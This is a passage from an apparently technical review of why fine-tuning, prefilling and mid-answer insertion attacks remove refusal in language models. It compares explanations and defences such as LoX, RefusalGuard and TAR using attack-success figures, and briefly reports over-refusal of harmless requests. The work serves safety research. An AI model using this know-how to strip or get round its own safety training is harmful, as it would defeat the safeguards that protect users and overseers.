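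The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is certain only where all the conditions hold. In experiments using 100 safe answers, they found a few large eigenvalues in the Fisher matrix. They did not measure curvature coupling, which would take too much computation, so their experiments don't test the $t^4$ law.

### Can overlap predict the damage?

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler overlap score instead of the full theory. They took the weight update from fine-tuning, compressed it with a random projection, and calculated $\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$. A high score means the update moved the weights far in directions that safe behaviour is sensitive to. They calculated the score for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning on seven datasets. The table shows how harmful the Llama model's answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

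| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Maths problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the two kinds of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful data, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. One exception was the set of Alpaca examples that Springer and colleagues had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. These examples did as much damage as the bad medical advice, but their overlap scores were not clearly higher than those of harmless data.

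The score did not clearly track harmfulness when models were fine-tuned with LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new strong directions, which make the original Fisher matrix less reliable. Fine-tuning the Llama model with LoRA on maths problems or dialogue summaries also left its harmfulness unchanged, so fine-tuning does not always measurably damage safety.

Full fine-tuning on maths problems gave Qwen a harmfulness score of 3.42, not far below the 3.98 for openly harmful data, even though the harmless datasets had much lower overlap. The overlap score also grows with the square of the update's size, so it may partly measure how much the model changed overall. Comparing how well the overlap score and update size alone predict harmfulness would show how much the sensitive directions add.

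### Restoring refusal with one example

If refusals share a response, as in the rank-1 layer, a single example should be able to restore many of them at once. *Safety at One Shot* reports such an effect. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training for ten passes on a single refusal to a question about bypassing security checks then lowered it to zero. The same treatment brought the rates for Mistral and Qwen models slightly below their original 23.6% and 12.1%. The models kept what they had learned from harmless tasks such as maths.

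Adding only the top 20 directions of the refusal's gradient to each weight matrix restored safety to its earlier level. The choice of refusal also mattered. In a Llama 2 model, one general refusal reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice left it at 15.2%. Refusals therefore seem to share a large common response, with some differences between topics.

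Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. In one Llama model, starting each answer with a fixed apology lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 2% without changing the weights. In another, it lowered the rate only from 86% to 35%. Much of what the models needed in order to refuse must have survived the fine-tuning.

These repairs show that a low-rank change can restore refusal, but not that fine-tuning removed it along the same directions. A gradient computed on the damaged model points in the direction that would restore refusal fastest, so the repair could strengthen refusal enough to outweigh compliance without reversing the original damage.

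### A narrower version of link 4

Link 4 currently lacks good support. Freezing the most important safety weights did not prevent the loss of refusal, and the top alignment directions accounted for only a small part of the damage from harmful training. The theory of curvature can explain how harmless training reaches sensitive directions, but that explanation would hold equally well if there were many such directions.

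A narrower claim is more plausible: refusals share much of the same response, so training against that shared part can undo many of them at once. This could help explain why ten harmful examples can remove refusals on many topics. It explains less about why training on maths tutoring damages safety, since that damage depends on how much the training changes the directions safety relies on, either from the start or as it continues.

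Comparing refusal with an equally narrow but harmless habit would also test this claim. If the harmless habit lasted much longer than refusal, something more specific to refusal would have to be causing its loss.

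## What else could make safety training shallow?

Fine-tuning may undo refusal for reasons that have nothing to do with rank. Safety training may change little beyond the opening words of an answer. Pretraining may outweigh safety training because it uses far more data. A model's training history may leave a direction along which later training moves it back toward its earlier behavior. Safety training may also hide harmful abilities without removing them.

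### The first few tokens

Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has been started, so safety training only has to supply the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tested the effect of giving base models openings like these. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

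Aligned models do seem to take this shortcut. The researchers compared aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. They also tested a prefilling attack, in which they started the aligned Llama 2's answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The model produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40.

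Fine-tuning attacks also mostly affect the first tokens of a response. When the researchers trained the aligned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, these tokens had the largest gradients and their probabilities changed the most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

Training on harmless data can change the model's predictions for the same tokens. The aligned model usually begins a helpful answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many training answers have no such opening, which produces large gradients on the first tokens. After ten steps of training on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%.

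Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps prevented most of this damage. The attack success rate after training on dialogue summaries was 3.8% instead of 23.4%, and the model learned the task just as well. In this model, most of the damage from harmless data therefore came from a few oversized early steps. The gradual start made no difference when the model was trained on harmful examples.

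The researchers also tested whether protecting the opening of a response preserves refusal. During fine-tuning, they combined the gradual start with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens' probabilities. This cut the attack success rate after harmful training from 88.9% to 4.6%. But a moderate penalty on every token cut it to 7.2%, so the choice of tokens matters less than the first result suggests. A penalty that keeps the refusal opening in place will also preserve refusal regardless of why it was fragile.

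Changing the safety training itself is a better test. The researchers gave Llama 2 extra training on examples where the refusal begins after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer then worked 2.8% of the time. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, it was 2.1%, compared with 23.4%. Training refusal at more token positions seems to make it harder to remove, although fine-tuning on harmful data still removed much of it. Comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary refusals would show how much of the gain came from the added depth.

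### Why would later tokens learn less?

The training data may be part of the cause. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one. Preference data may have the same bias. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal that distinguishes preferred answers is often concentrated in the early tokens.

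Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, blame the structure of next-token training instead. They measure the gradient from each position $t$,

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\right\rVert$$

and give two reasons why it should shrink as $t$ grows. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

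The first reason is doubtful for a transformer, because the gradient from every position passes back through the same number of layers. Both reasons would apply to any other kind of fine-tuning, yet models do learn to write long answers.

Bach and colleagues give stronger evidence for where safety training leaves models unchanged than for why. They identified tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does, and lowered those tokens' scores as the model wrote. This cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting, not harmful words. One of their comparisons paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change in version rather than from safety training.

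Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a proof in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They call a base model autoregressively consistent if, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which it gives each next token of the answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Far enough into an answer, such a model puts almost all of its probability on a single continuation.

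Tokens that the model already expects contribute little to the gradient. If the right token has probability $p$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to that token's score has size $1-p$. That size is 0.9 for a first token with probability 0.1, but only 0.01 for a later token with probability 0.99. The early tokens therefore determine almost all of the first training step.

That step also hardly changes the later tokens, because a probability close to 1 responds very little to small changes in the scores. The model is still nearly certain about them at the next step, so the argument repeats. If $\epsilon_k$ bounds the uncertainty about later tokens after $k$ steps, then

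$$\epsilon_{k+1}=\epsilon_k+C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\;\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert+\frac{B}{2}\eta^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, $C$ bounds how fast the scores change with the weights, and $B$ bounds the second derivative of the probabilities. While this sum stays small, the later tokens keep nearly the probabilities they had in the base model. The same holds for DPO. The base model is just as certain how a harmful answer continues once it has begun, so DPO has little gradient with which to suppress the rest of it.

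The theorem limits the learning rate so that all the steps together move the weights only a short way, which is part of why the later tokens can't change. The near-certainty it assumes is also an idealisation. In the two Llama base models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5. The average of $1-p$ is then also about 0.5, or half its maximum, which would weaken learning on later tokens without stopping it.

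*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training that scores whole answers. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of an answer once its first $t$ tokens are known. Position $t$ contributes to the gradient only through the covariance between $h_t$ and the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$. If the first three tokens settle whether an answer will be harmful, $h_t$ no longer varies after them, and every later position contributes zero. This version of the argument holds even if the model is uncertain of the exact words.

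A model that starts by refusing can still give a harmful answer if someone alters its response partway through. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run for a while and then inserted a short piece of a harmful answer. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 chat models then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening helped less against this attack than against prefilling. With 50 harmful tokens, this attack succeeded 22.3% of the time and prefilling 9.0%. So a model can learn to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer and still fail when it appears in the middle.

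A model's activations seem to still encode harm as it writes a harmful answer, but the model apparently doesn't act on this information. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into partly written answers and read the model's activations there. The longer a harmful answer had run, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

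Next-token training does not determine how deep safety training goes, either. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training DPO in stages raised the suppression of harmful answers at token positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before it commits to a decision, and training changed the tokens of that assessment most. The theories therefore describe the effect of standard refusal data, and different data or another training schedule can change the result.

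### Pretraining outweighs safety training

To support their claim that models return to their pretrained behaviour, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure can bring it close to its earlier behaviour using far less data than alignment did. They offer a theorem meant to explain this fragility.

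The theorem considers a model trained on three datasets pooled together: a large one for pretraining ($D_1$), a smaller one for alignment ($D_2$) and a little new data. As the new data grow, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others, but at rates that depend on their sizes. Ji and colleagues compare this with two springs under the same force, where the stiffer spring stretches less:

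$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1\approx|D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and dataset $i$. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, the new data would move the model 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

Pooling leaves out the order of training. If a pool held 1,000 harmful answers for every refusal, a model that matched it would refuse about 0.1% of the time. Aligned models almost always refuse, because safety training comes last. Since pooling can't explain why safety training works so well at first, its account of how that training fails is uncertain.

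The experiments give the idea more support. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, as expected if the model were returning to a resting point. They repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and on versions of TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. Larger models and longer pretraining both made safety fall faster at first and more slowly later.

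Larger models also tend to learn new data of any kind faster, so a steeper fall doesn't necessarily mean that they are returning to their earlier behavior. The TinyLlama versions come from a single training run, and their amounts of training data differ by only half. Models trained to write positive film reviews lost that habit in the same way, so elasticity isn't specific to safety.

Under the spring formula, more alignment data should make the spring stiffer, so the same attack should do less damage. But in the experiments, models trained on more safe answers started out safer, lost that safety faster, and ended up less safe. Ji and colleagues call this rebound and count it as part of elasticity, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

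There is some direct evidence that harmless fine-tuning moves models back towards pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen for either large or moderate gradients. Llama 3.1 8B ended up closer to its base model after training on large-gradient examples than on moderate-gradient ones (a KL divergence of 0.51 versus 0.68), and attacks on it succeeded more often (15.1% versus 4.9%). Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

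The return was much harder to see in the weights. In the last layer, updates from large-gradient examples pointed only slightly more towards the base model's weights than updates from medium-gradient ones, and in the middle layers there was no difference. The large-gradient examples were mostly short answers to questions the chat model would have answered at length. This mismatch is greatest at the start of an answer, so it also fits the first-token explanation.

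### Narrow refusals rebound faster

Huang and colleagues, in their work on alignment dynamics, derive a rebound that depends on the model's current answers and not on the size of the pretraining data. Suppose a model refuses with probability $\pi^+$ and complies with probability $\pi^-$. Let $\tilde\pi^+$ be its next-token probabilities when the answer will turn out to be a refusal, and $\tilde\pi^-$ the same for compliance. In the simplest case, where training on one token has no effect on the scores of the others, a step of supervised fine-tuning changes the refusal rate in proportion to

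$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[\underbrace{-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi^+_i)^2+\pi^-\sum_i(\tilde\pi^-_i)^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)\cdot p}_{\text{drive}}\Big]$$

where $p$ holds the token frequencies in the new data. The drive depends on whether the new data look more like refusals or like compliance. The rebound pushes against whatever the model now does, and it is strongest when the answers are all alike.

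For example, suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and has ten equally likely ways to begin a harmful answer. If every refusal opens with the same token, the first sum is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If refusals instead have 16 equally common opening tokens, the sum is 1/16 and the rebound is −0.05. The factor $\pi^+\pi^-$ also shrinks to zero once the opening determines the outcome, much as in Young's argument.

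The rebound depends on the new data, because the two terms cancel if those data match what the model would have written anyway. This could be why training on a model's own answers did so little harm in Fraser and colleagues' experiments.

To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of refusals that ranged from a fixed template to many styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or Alpaca. In both cases, the models with narrower refusals lost their safety faster, even though all had started equally safe. Elasticity can't explain this difference, because the pretraining was the same. The low-rank explanation could, because Labunets found that repetitive refusals also tend to produce more concentrated gradients. Measuring the rank of the four safety updates would be a first step towards telling the two explanations apart.

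Rebound also works in the opposite direction. A model that had learned misaligned behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of training on harmless answers. Some effects of training remain after it is reversed. When Huang and colleagues trained a model for safety, reversed that training, and then trained it for safety again, it learned faster the second time. The effect was larger after a longer first round, even though reversal had returned all the models to about the same safety score. Two models can therefore look equally unsafe even though one needs much less training to start refusing again.

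The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and it assumes that the way training on one example affects another stays roughly constant. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the two forces in the language models, so their experiments test only the general pattern.

### A direction of return

Poppi and Lukas (2026) suggest in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* that the large early phases of training create a dominant pattern of behaviour, and that alignment moves the model only a short way from it. The model would then tend to drift back during later fine-tuning. They use the training history to define a reversion direction, which points from the aligned model towards a stand-in for the earlier state, and measure how closely the drift in the model's activations follows it.

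The cosine similarity between the drift and this direction was 0.429 after the first update on harmless data and 0.647 by step 20. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions. That is a weak test, because a language model's activations vary more in some directions than in others, and almost any drift may favour the directions where they vary most.

The intervention is more convincing evidence. Blocking movement along the reversion direction reduced harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. Movement along this direction therefore accounts for much of the damage, but not all of it. The final drift had a similarity of −0.211 with the direction, so the blocked model ended up slightly further from its earlier state than when it began. Poppi and Lukas do not claim that this is the only safety direction.

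As with the refusal direction, a single direction leading from the aligned model back to the base model doesn't imply that the update is low-rank. A straight line joins any two points, so such a direction always exists, even if the update has full rank.

### Harmful abilities stay in the model

Finally, safety training may make harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to write them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues this by analogy with training models to reason, where some studies found that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has.

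The first-token results show how this could work. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$\pi(h\,|\,x)=\pi(h_1\,|\,x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\,|\,x,h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If training lowers the first factor to zero and leaves the second at 1, the model never gives the answer but can still write all of it after the first token. The success of prefilling shows that a good deal of the second factor survives in real models. Ten harmful examples are also far too few to teach a model about 11 categories of harm, so the attack must mostly bring back what was already there.

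Something similar happens with unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Huang and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of harmless, loosely related text brought back the supposedly removed knowledge.

Suppression explains why harmful answers are high-quality as soon as refusal fails. It doesn't explain why refusal fails so easily, or why training on harmless data weakens it in some models and not in others, since a model could keep its harmful knowledge and still have refusal that is hard to remove. Suppression does predict that a model that never learned the harmful material would have less to recover, and filtering the pretraining data is one way to test that.

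### What would tell the explanations apart?

The table shows what each explanation predicts about how long refusal lasts under the same later fine-tuning. Each column changes one factor and keeps the others fixed.

| Explanation | Higher update rank | More token positions covered | More safety data | More pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Longer | No change | No change | No change |
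| First tokens | No change | Longer | No change if refusals still come first | No clear prediction |
| Elasticity | No change | No change | Longer by the formula, shorter in the experiments | Shorter |
| Narrow refusals | No change | No change | Longer only if more varied | No change |
| Direction of return | No change | No change | Longer if alignment becomes a larger phase | Shorter |
| Suppression | No change | No change | No change | Depends on the harmful content |

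Most of these explanations can be true at the same time. Suppression explains why harmful answers come back, and the others explain why the refusals that blocked them fail. If refusals all began the same way, they would be both shallow and narrow. Curvature can bend harmless training into sensitive directions, which could be how any of these weaknesses leads to damage.

These explanations overlap, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Refusals that begin at many positions and in many styles cover more tokens, are less narrow, and probably produce a higher-rank update. If they last longer, any of these three differences could be the reason. To attribute the result to rank, researchers would need the clean test of link 5, perhaps using LoRA to vary the rank on the same safety data.

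Not all of these explanations can be sufficient on their own. Elasticity isn't, because narrower refusals disappeared faster after identical pretraining. The effect of the gradual start is hard to explain by low rank alone, because both runs on dialogue summaries began from the same aligned Llama 2, with the same safety update at the same rank, and one lost far less refusal than the other.

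## Does changing how safety is stored make it harder to undo?

If link 5 is right, refusal should last longer when training spreads it over more directions. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against fine-tuning, but most change something else, such as how strong refusal is, what fine-tuning can alter, or what the model knows. Their results still bear on link 5, because if refusal can become durable while staying in a few directions, concentration alone doesn't make it fragile.

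### Strengthening the directions already in use

LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, does the opposite of what link 5 recommends. Perin and colleagues find the top $k$ output directions of the safety update $\Delta W$, then add the part of the update along those directions a second time, scaled by a factor $\alpha$:

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,U_kU_k^\top\Delta W$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the top output directions. LoX requires no further training, only the weights from before and after safety training. In the main test, Perin and colleagues used a Llama-2-7B model trained with DPO on 65,600 preference examples. They set $k$ to 6, the model's recovery rank, and $\alpha$ to 1.25. This made the six strongest directions in each matrix's update 2.25 times as strong and left the rest unchanged, which lowered the update's stable rank.

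They then fine-tuned the model with and without LoX. The table shows how many of the model's answers to 100 harmful requests got the worst possible score from GPT-4o mini.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples (Pure Bad) | 63% | 9% |
| Ten obedience examples (identity shifting) | 84.3% | 42.3% |

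Some of these numbers are unreliable. The 42.3% is the average of three runs that gave 12%, 38% and 77%. The maths result without LoX is 11% in this comparison but 15% elsewhere in the paper, for what appears to be the same model and training. For a model trained on 22,500 examples, the paper gives 33%, 47% and 53% for the same case. Separate runs or an inconsistent judge could account for some of these gaps. The gaps are too small to explain the large improvements on Dolly and the harmful examples, but they make differences of a few points meaningless.

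LoX was less effective against stronger fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues trained for longer and at higher learning rates, then compared the models that had learned each task best. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the rate of harmful answers was 33% with LoX and 60% without it. After fine-tuning on maths, the rates were 5% with LoX and 16% without it. At the highest learning rate on maths, LoX gave no lasting benefit and was worse than no defence after the second epoch.

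The results also varied between models. In two Mistral models, LoX greatly reduced the damage from the obedience examples but lowered the rate after Alpaca by only three points. In the Llama model trained on 22,500 examples, it raised the rate after the obedience examples from 69.3% to 81.3%. Even before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the main model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 and shortened some of its refusals to a single word. With a larger factor, the model began to write nonsense.

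The earlier model with three weights shows why a larger safety weight alone could help. Its aligned weights were (1, 1, 0), and training on one harmless example reduced its safety response from 1 to 0.36. If the safety weight starts at 2.25 instead, the same example leaves a response of 0.81. If the model refuses whenever the response is above 0.5, only the strengthened version still refuses after this training, even though both safety updates have rank 1.

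Perin and colleagues found something similar when they mapped the rate of harmful answers over a two-dimensional slice of weight space. The ordinary aligned model was close to the edge of the safe region, and fine-tuning pushed it out. LoX moved the model further inside, so it stayed in the safe region after the same fine-tuning.

### Does fine-tuning cancel the top directions?

Their own explanation for the loss of safety is that fine-tuning counteracts the top directions of the safety update. To test it, they measured how much of the total change from the base model lay in those directions before and after fine-tuning on maths:

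$$R=\frac{\lVert U_kU_k^\top M\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert}$$

$M$ is the safety update before fine-tuning, and the sum of the safety and fine-tuning updates afterwards. The share fell in all four Llama models tested, and models that kept a larger fraction of it tended to stay safer.

However, the share can fall even if fine-tuning cancels nothing, because its update makes the total larger. The last column of the table shows what the shares would be for the model trained on 65,600 examples if fine-tuning added a change 1.5 times the size of the safety update, spread evenly over all output directions.

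| Top directions counted | Share before | Share after, measured | Share after, if nothing cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The figure of 1.5 is chosen to match the first row, but it also closely matches the other three. The measurements therefore give no sign that fine-tuning targets the safety directions. This agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that new updates were not concentrated in the top directions of the alignment update.

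Neither model gave harmful answers before the maths fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model with less safety data gave harmful answers 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the model trained on 22,500 examples. The same calculation fits the second model if the fine-tuning change is about 2.2 times the size of the safety update. More safety data may simply have produced a larger safety update, which the same maths training disturbed less.

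More safety data did not always help. Models trained on 32,800 and 45,000 examples ended at 32% and 36%. In Mistral, the rate after maths was 22% with more safety data and 12% with less. Ji and colleagues, who used smaller safety datasets, also found that models with more safety training lost their safety faster.

### More directions or fewer?

Perin and colleagues also varied the number of directions that LoX strengthens, and of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing link 5. Against the ten obedience examples, the effect of strengthening more directions depended on the factor. With a factor of 0.5, harmful answers fell steadily, from 97.6% with six directions to 51% with all of them. With a factor of 1, harmful answers were lowest with 100 directions, at 7.3%, but strengthening all of them gave 84.7%, no better than without LoX.

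Rank and size vary together in these comparisons, because strengthening more directions by the same factor changes the weights more. The size of the added change is roughly the factor times the share of the safety update in the strengthened directions. The table shows four settings where this size is similar.

| Directions strengthened | Factor | Size added, relative to the safety update | Harmful answers |
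|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.25 | Below 0.48 | 42.3% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 54.6% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 69.3% |
| All | 0.5 | 0.50 | 51.0% |

The table shows no clear trend with the number of directions. The first row averages three runs that ranged from 12% to 77%, so there could still be a moderate effect in either direction. All four models also retain the whole original safety update and differ only in what LoX added to it.

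### Shielding refusal during fine-tuning

Another kind of defence leaves refusal where it is and limits what fine-tuning can do to it. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first find the cone of refusal directions in an aligned model's activations. They then freeze the model's weights and fine-tune it by learning small edits to the activations. The training loss includes a penalty on edits along the refusal directions:

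$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the activations before and after an edit, $P$ is the projection onto the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is averaged over the edited positions. For example, if refusal lies along the first axis, an edit of (3, 4) has a penalty of $9\lambda$, while an equally large edit of (0, 5) has no penalty.

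The main test measured how often each model gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70.5% of AdvBench requests harmfully after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 0.85% with RefusalGuard and 23% with circuit breakers, a method that scrambles the activations that harmful text produces. Results for Gemma 2 9B were similar.

The benefit was smaller on a second measure. With LoRA, 67% of Llama's answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 21% with RefusalGuard. The 21% figure is hard to reconcile with a reported refusal rate of 99%. RefusalGuard also reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 67%.

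Shielding refusal's directions prevented its loss, which is evidence for link 4, whereas freezing safety-critical weights didn't preserve refusal in Wei and colleagues' experiments. But Asif and Mohammadi Amiri didn't compare their method with one that shields the same number of random directions, so they can't rule out that the penalty works partly by making it harder to learn anything from the harmful examples. The lower maths score might be a sign of this.

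RefusalGuard doesn't test link 5, because refusal stays in the same directions throughout. It also helps only those who control the fine-tuning, such as a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train without the penalty.

Protecting a fixed set of directions may also miss changes in where the model stores safety behaviour. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) find that fine-tuned models keep the overall shape of their loss on harmful content. They infer that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space without erasing it. Their repair method uses the preserved shape to reduce harmful answers.

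### Teaching a model to refuse in more than one way

A more direct way to spread refusal out is to remove the refusal direction during safety training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. The ReFAT method simulates this removal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including a Llama 3 8B model trained with ReFAT.

The researchers tested each model against nine attacks. For each attack, they tried 40 training settings and chose the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a knowledge test by more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. Only two of the five defended models showed even a partial improvement, and the ReFAT model was not one of them.

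This counts against the idea that refusal would last if it didn't depend on a single direction in the activations. It is weaker evidence about weight updates, because Hossain and colleagues did not measure whether ReFAT produced a higher-rank update.

The training method also affects how widely refusal is spread over a model's parts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) taught refusal to Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO. They then copied activations between harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much each attention head and MLP contributed to refusal.

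In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect on refusal after supervised fine-tuning, while ORPO spread the effect over many MLPs. In Gemma, both methods spread it fairly evenly over all the tested components. The same kind of training can therefore concentrate refusal in one model and spread it out in another.

Spreading refusal over more components did not reliably make the models safer. On a set of harmful requests that included several kinds of jailbreak, Gemma gave harmful answers 31% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and never after ORPO, although refusal was spread out in both versions. Refusal was more concentrated in Llama, which gave harmful answers about as often as Gemma after supervised fine-tuning (34.3%). Nguyen and colleagues' own measurements in Gemma don't fit their explanation that both models were weak after supervised fine-tuning because refusal was concentrated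 in attention heads.

They conclude that no method gave all three properties they wanted: refusal that isn't concentrated, safety that doesn't reduce other abilities, and behaviour that small edits can correct. For example, the Gemma model trained with ORPO refused 31.6% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the one trained on written reasoning refused 0.8%.

The experiment tested jailbreaks and edits to activations, not further fine-tuning, so it can't show whether spread-out refusal lasts longer. Nguyen and colleagues have released their models, and fine-tuning them would be an easy first test. The result would still be hard to interpret, because ORPO used different training examples and because how widely refusal is spread over components is different from rank.

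### Rehearsing the attack

Some methods train for durability directly. The best known is TAR (tampering attack resistance), whose loss has the form

$$\mathbb E_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{safety}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the model's current weights. At each step, TAR simulates a short round of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes TAR alongside SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and argues that such defences are easy to defeat.

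TAR's loss does not involve rank. If TAR worked, it could still be a useful test, because researchers could check whether its weights stored refusal in more directions than ordinary training does.

So far, TAR has reduced harmfulness only slightly, and it can make a model much less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a published TAR version of Llama 3 8B reduced the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR versions of three models themselves, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 in one and did not improve in the other two.

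None of the six other defences trained on the same three models withstood the full set of attacks. Four stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. The other two damaged the Llama models so badly that the models scored 7% to 9% on the knowledge test, and harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70.

Defences looked much better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that were only 2% harmful. Against this attack, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every tuned defence. A strong result against one mild attack is therefore poor evidence that a defence is durable, and this applies to LoX too. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that researchers often report their own defences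 resisting thousands of steps, whereas the best defences last several hundred in outside tests.

These failures show that durability is hard to achieve even when training aims for it directly. But they don't refute link 5, because none of the tests measured whether the defences had changed the rank of refusal.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering pretraining data is a way to test the suppression explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents filtering as a response to the fragility of safety fine-tuning.

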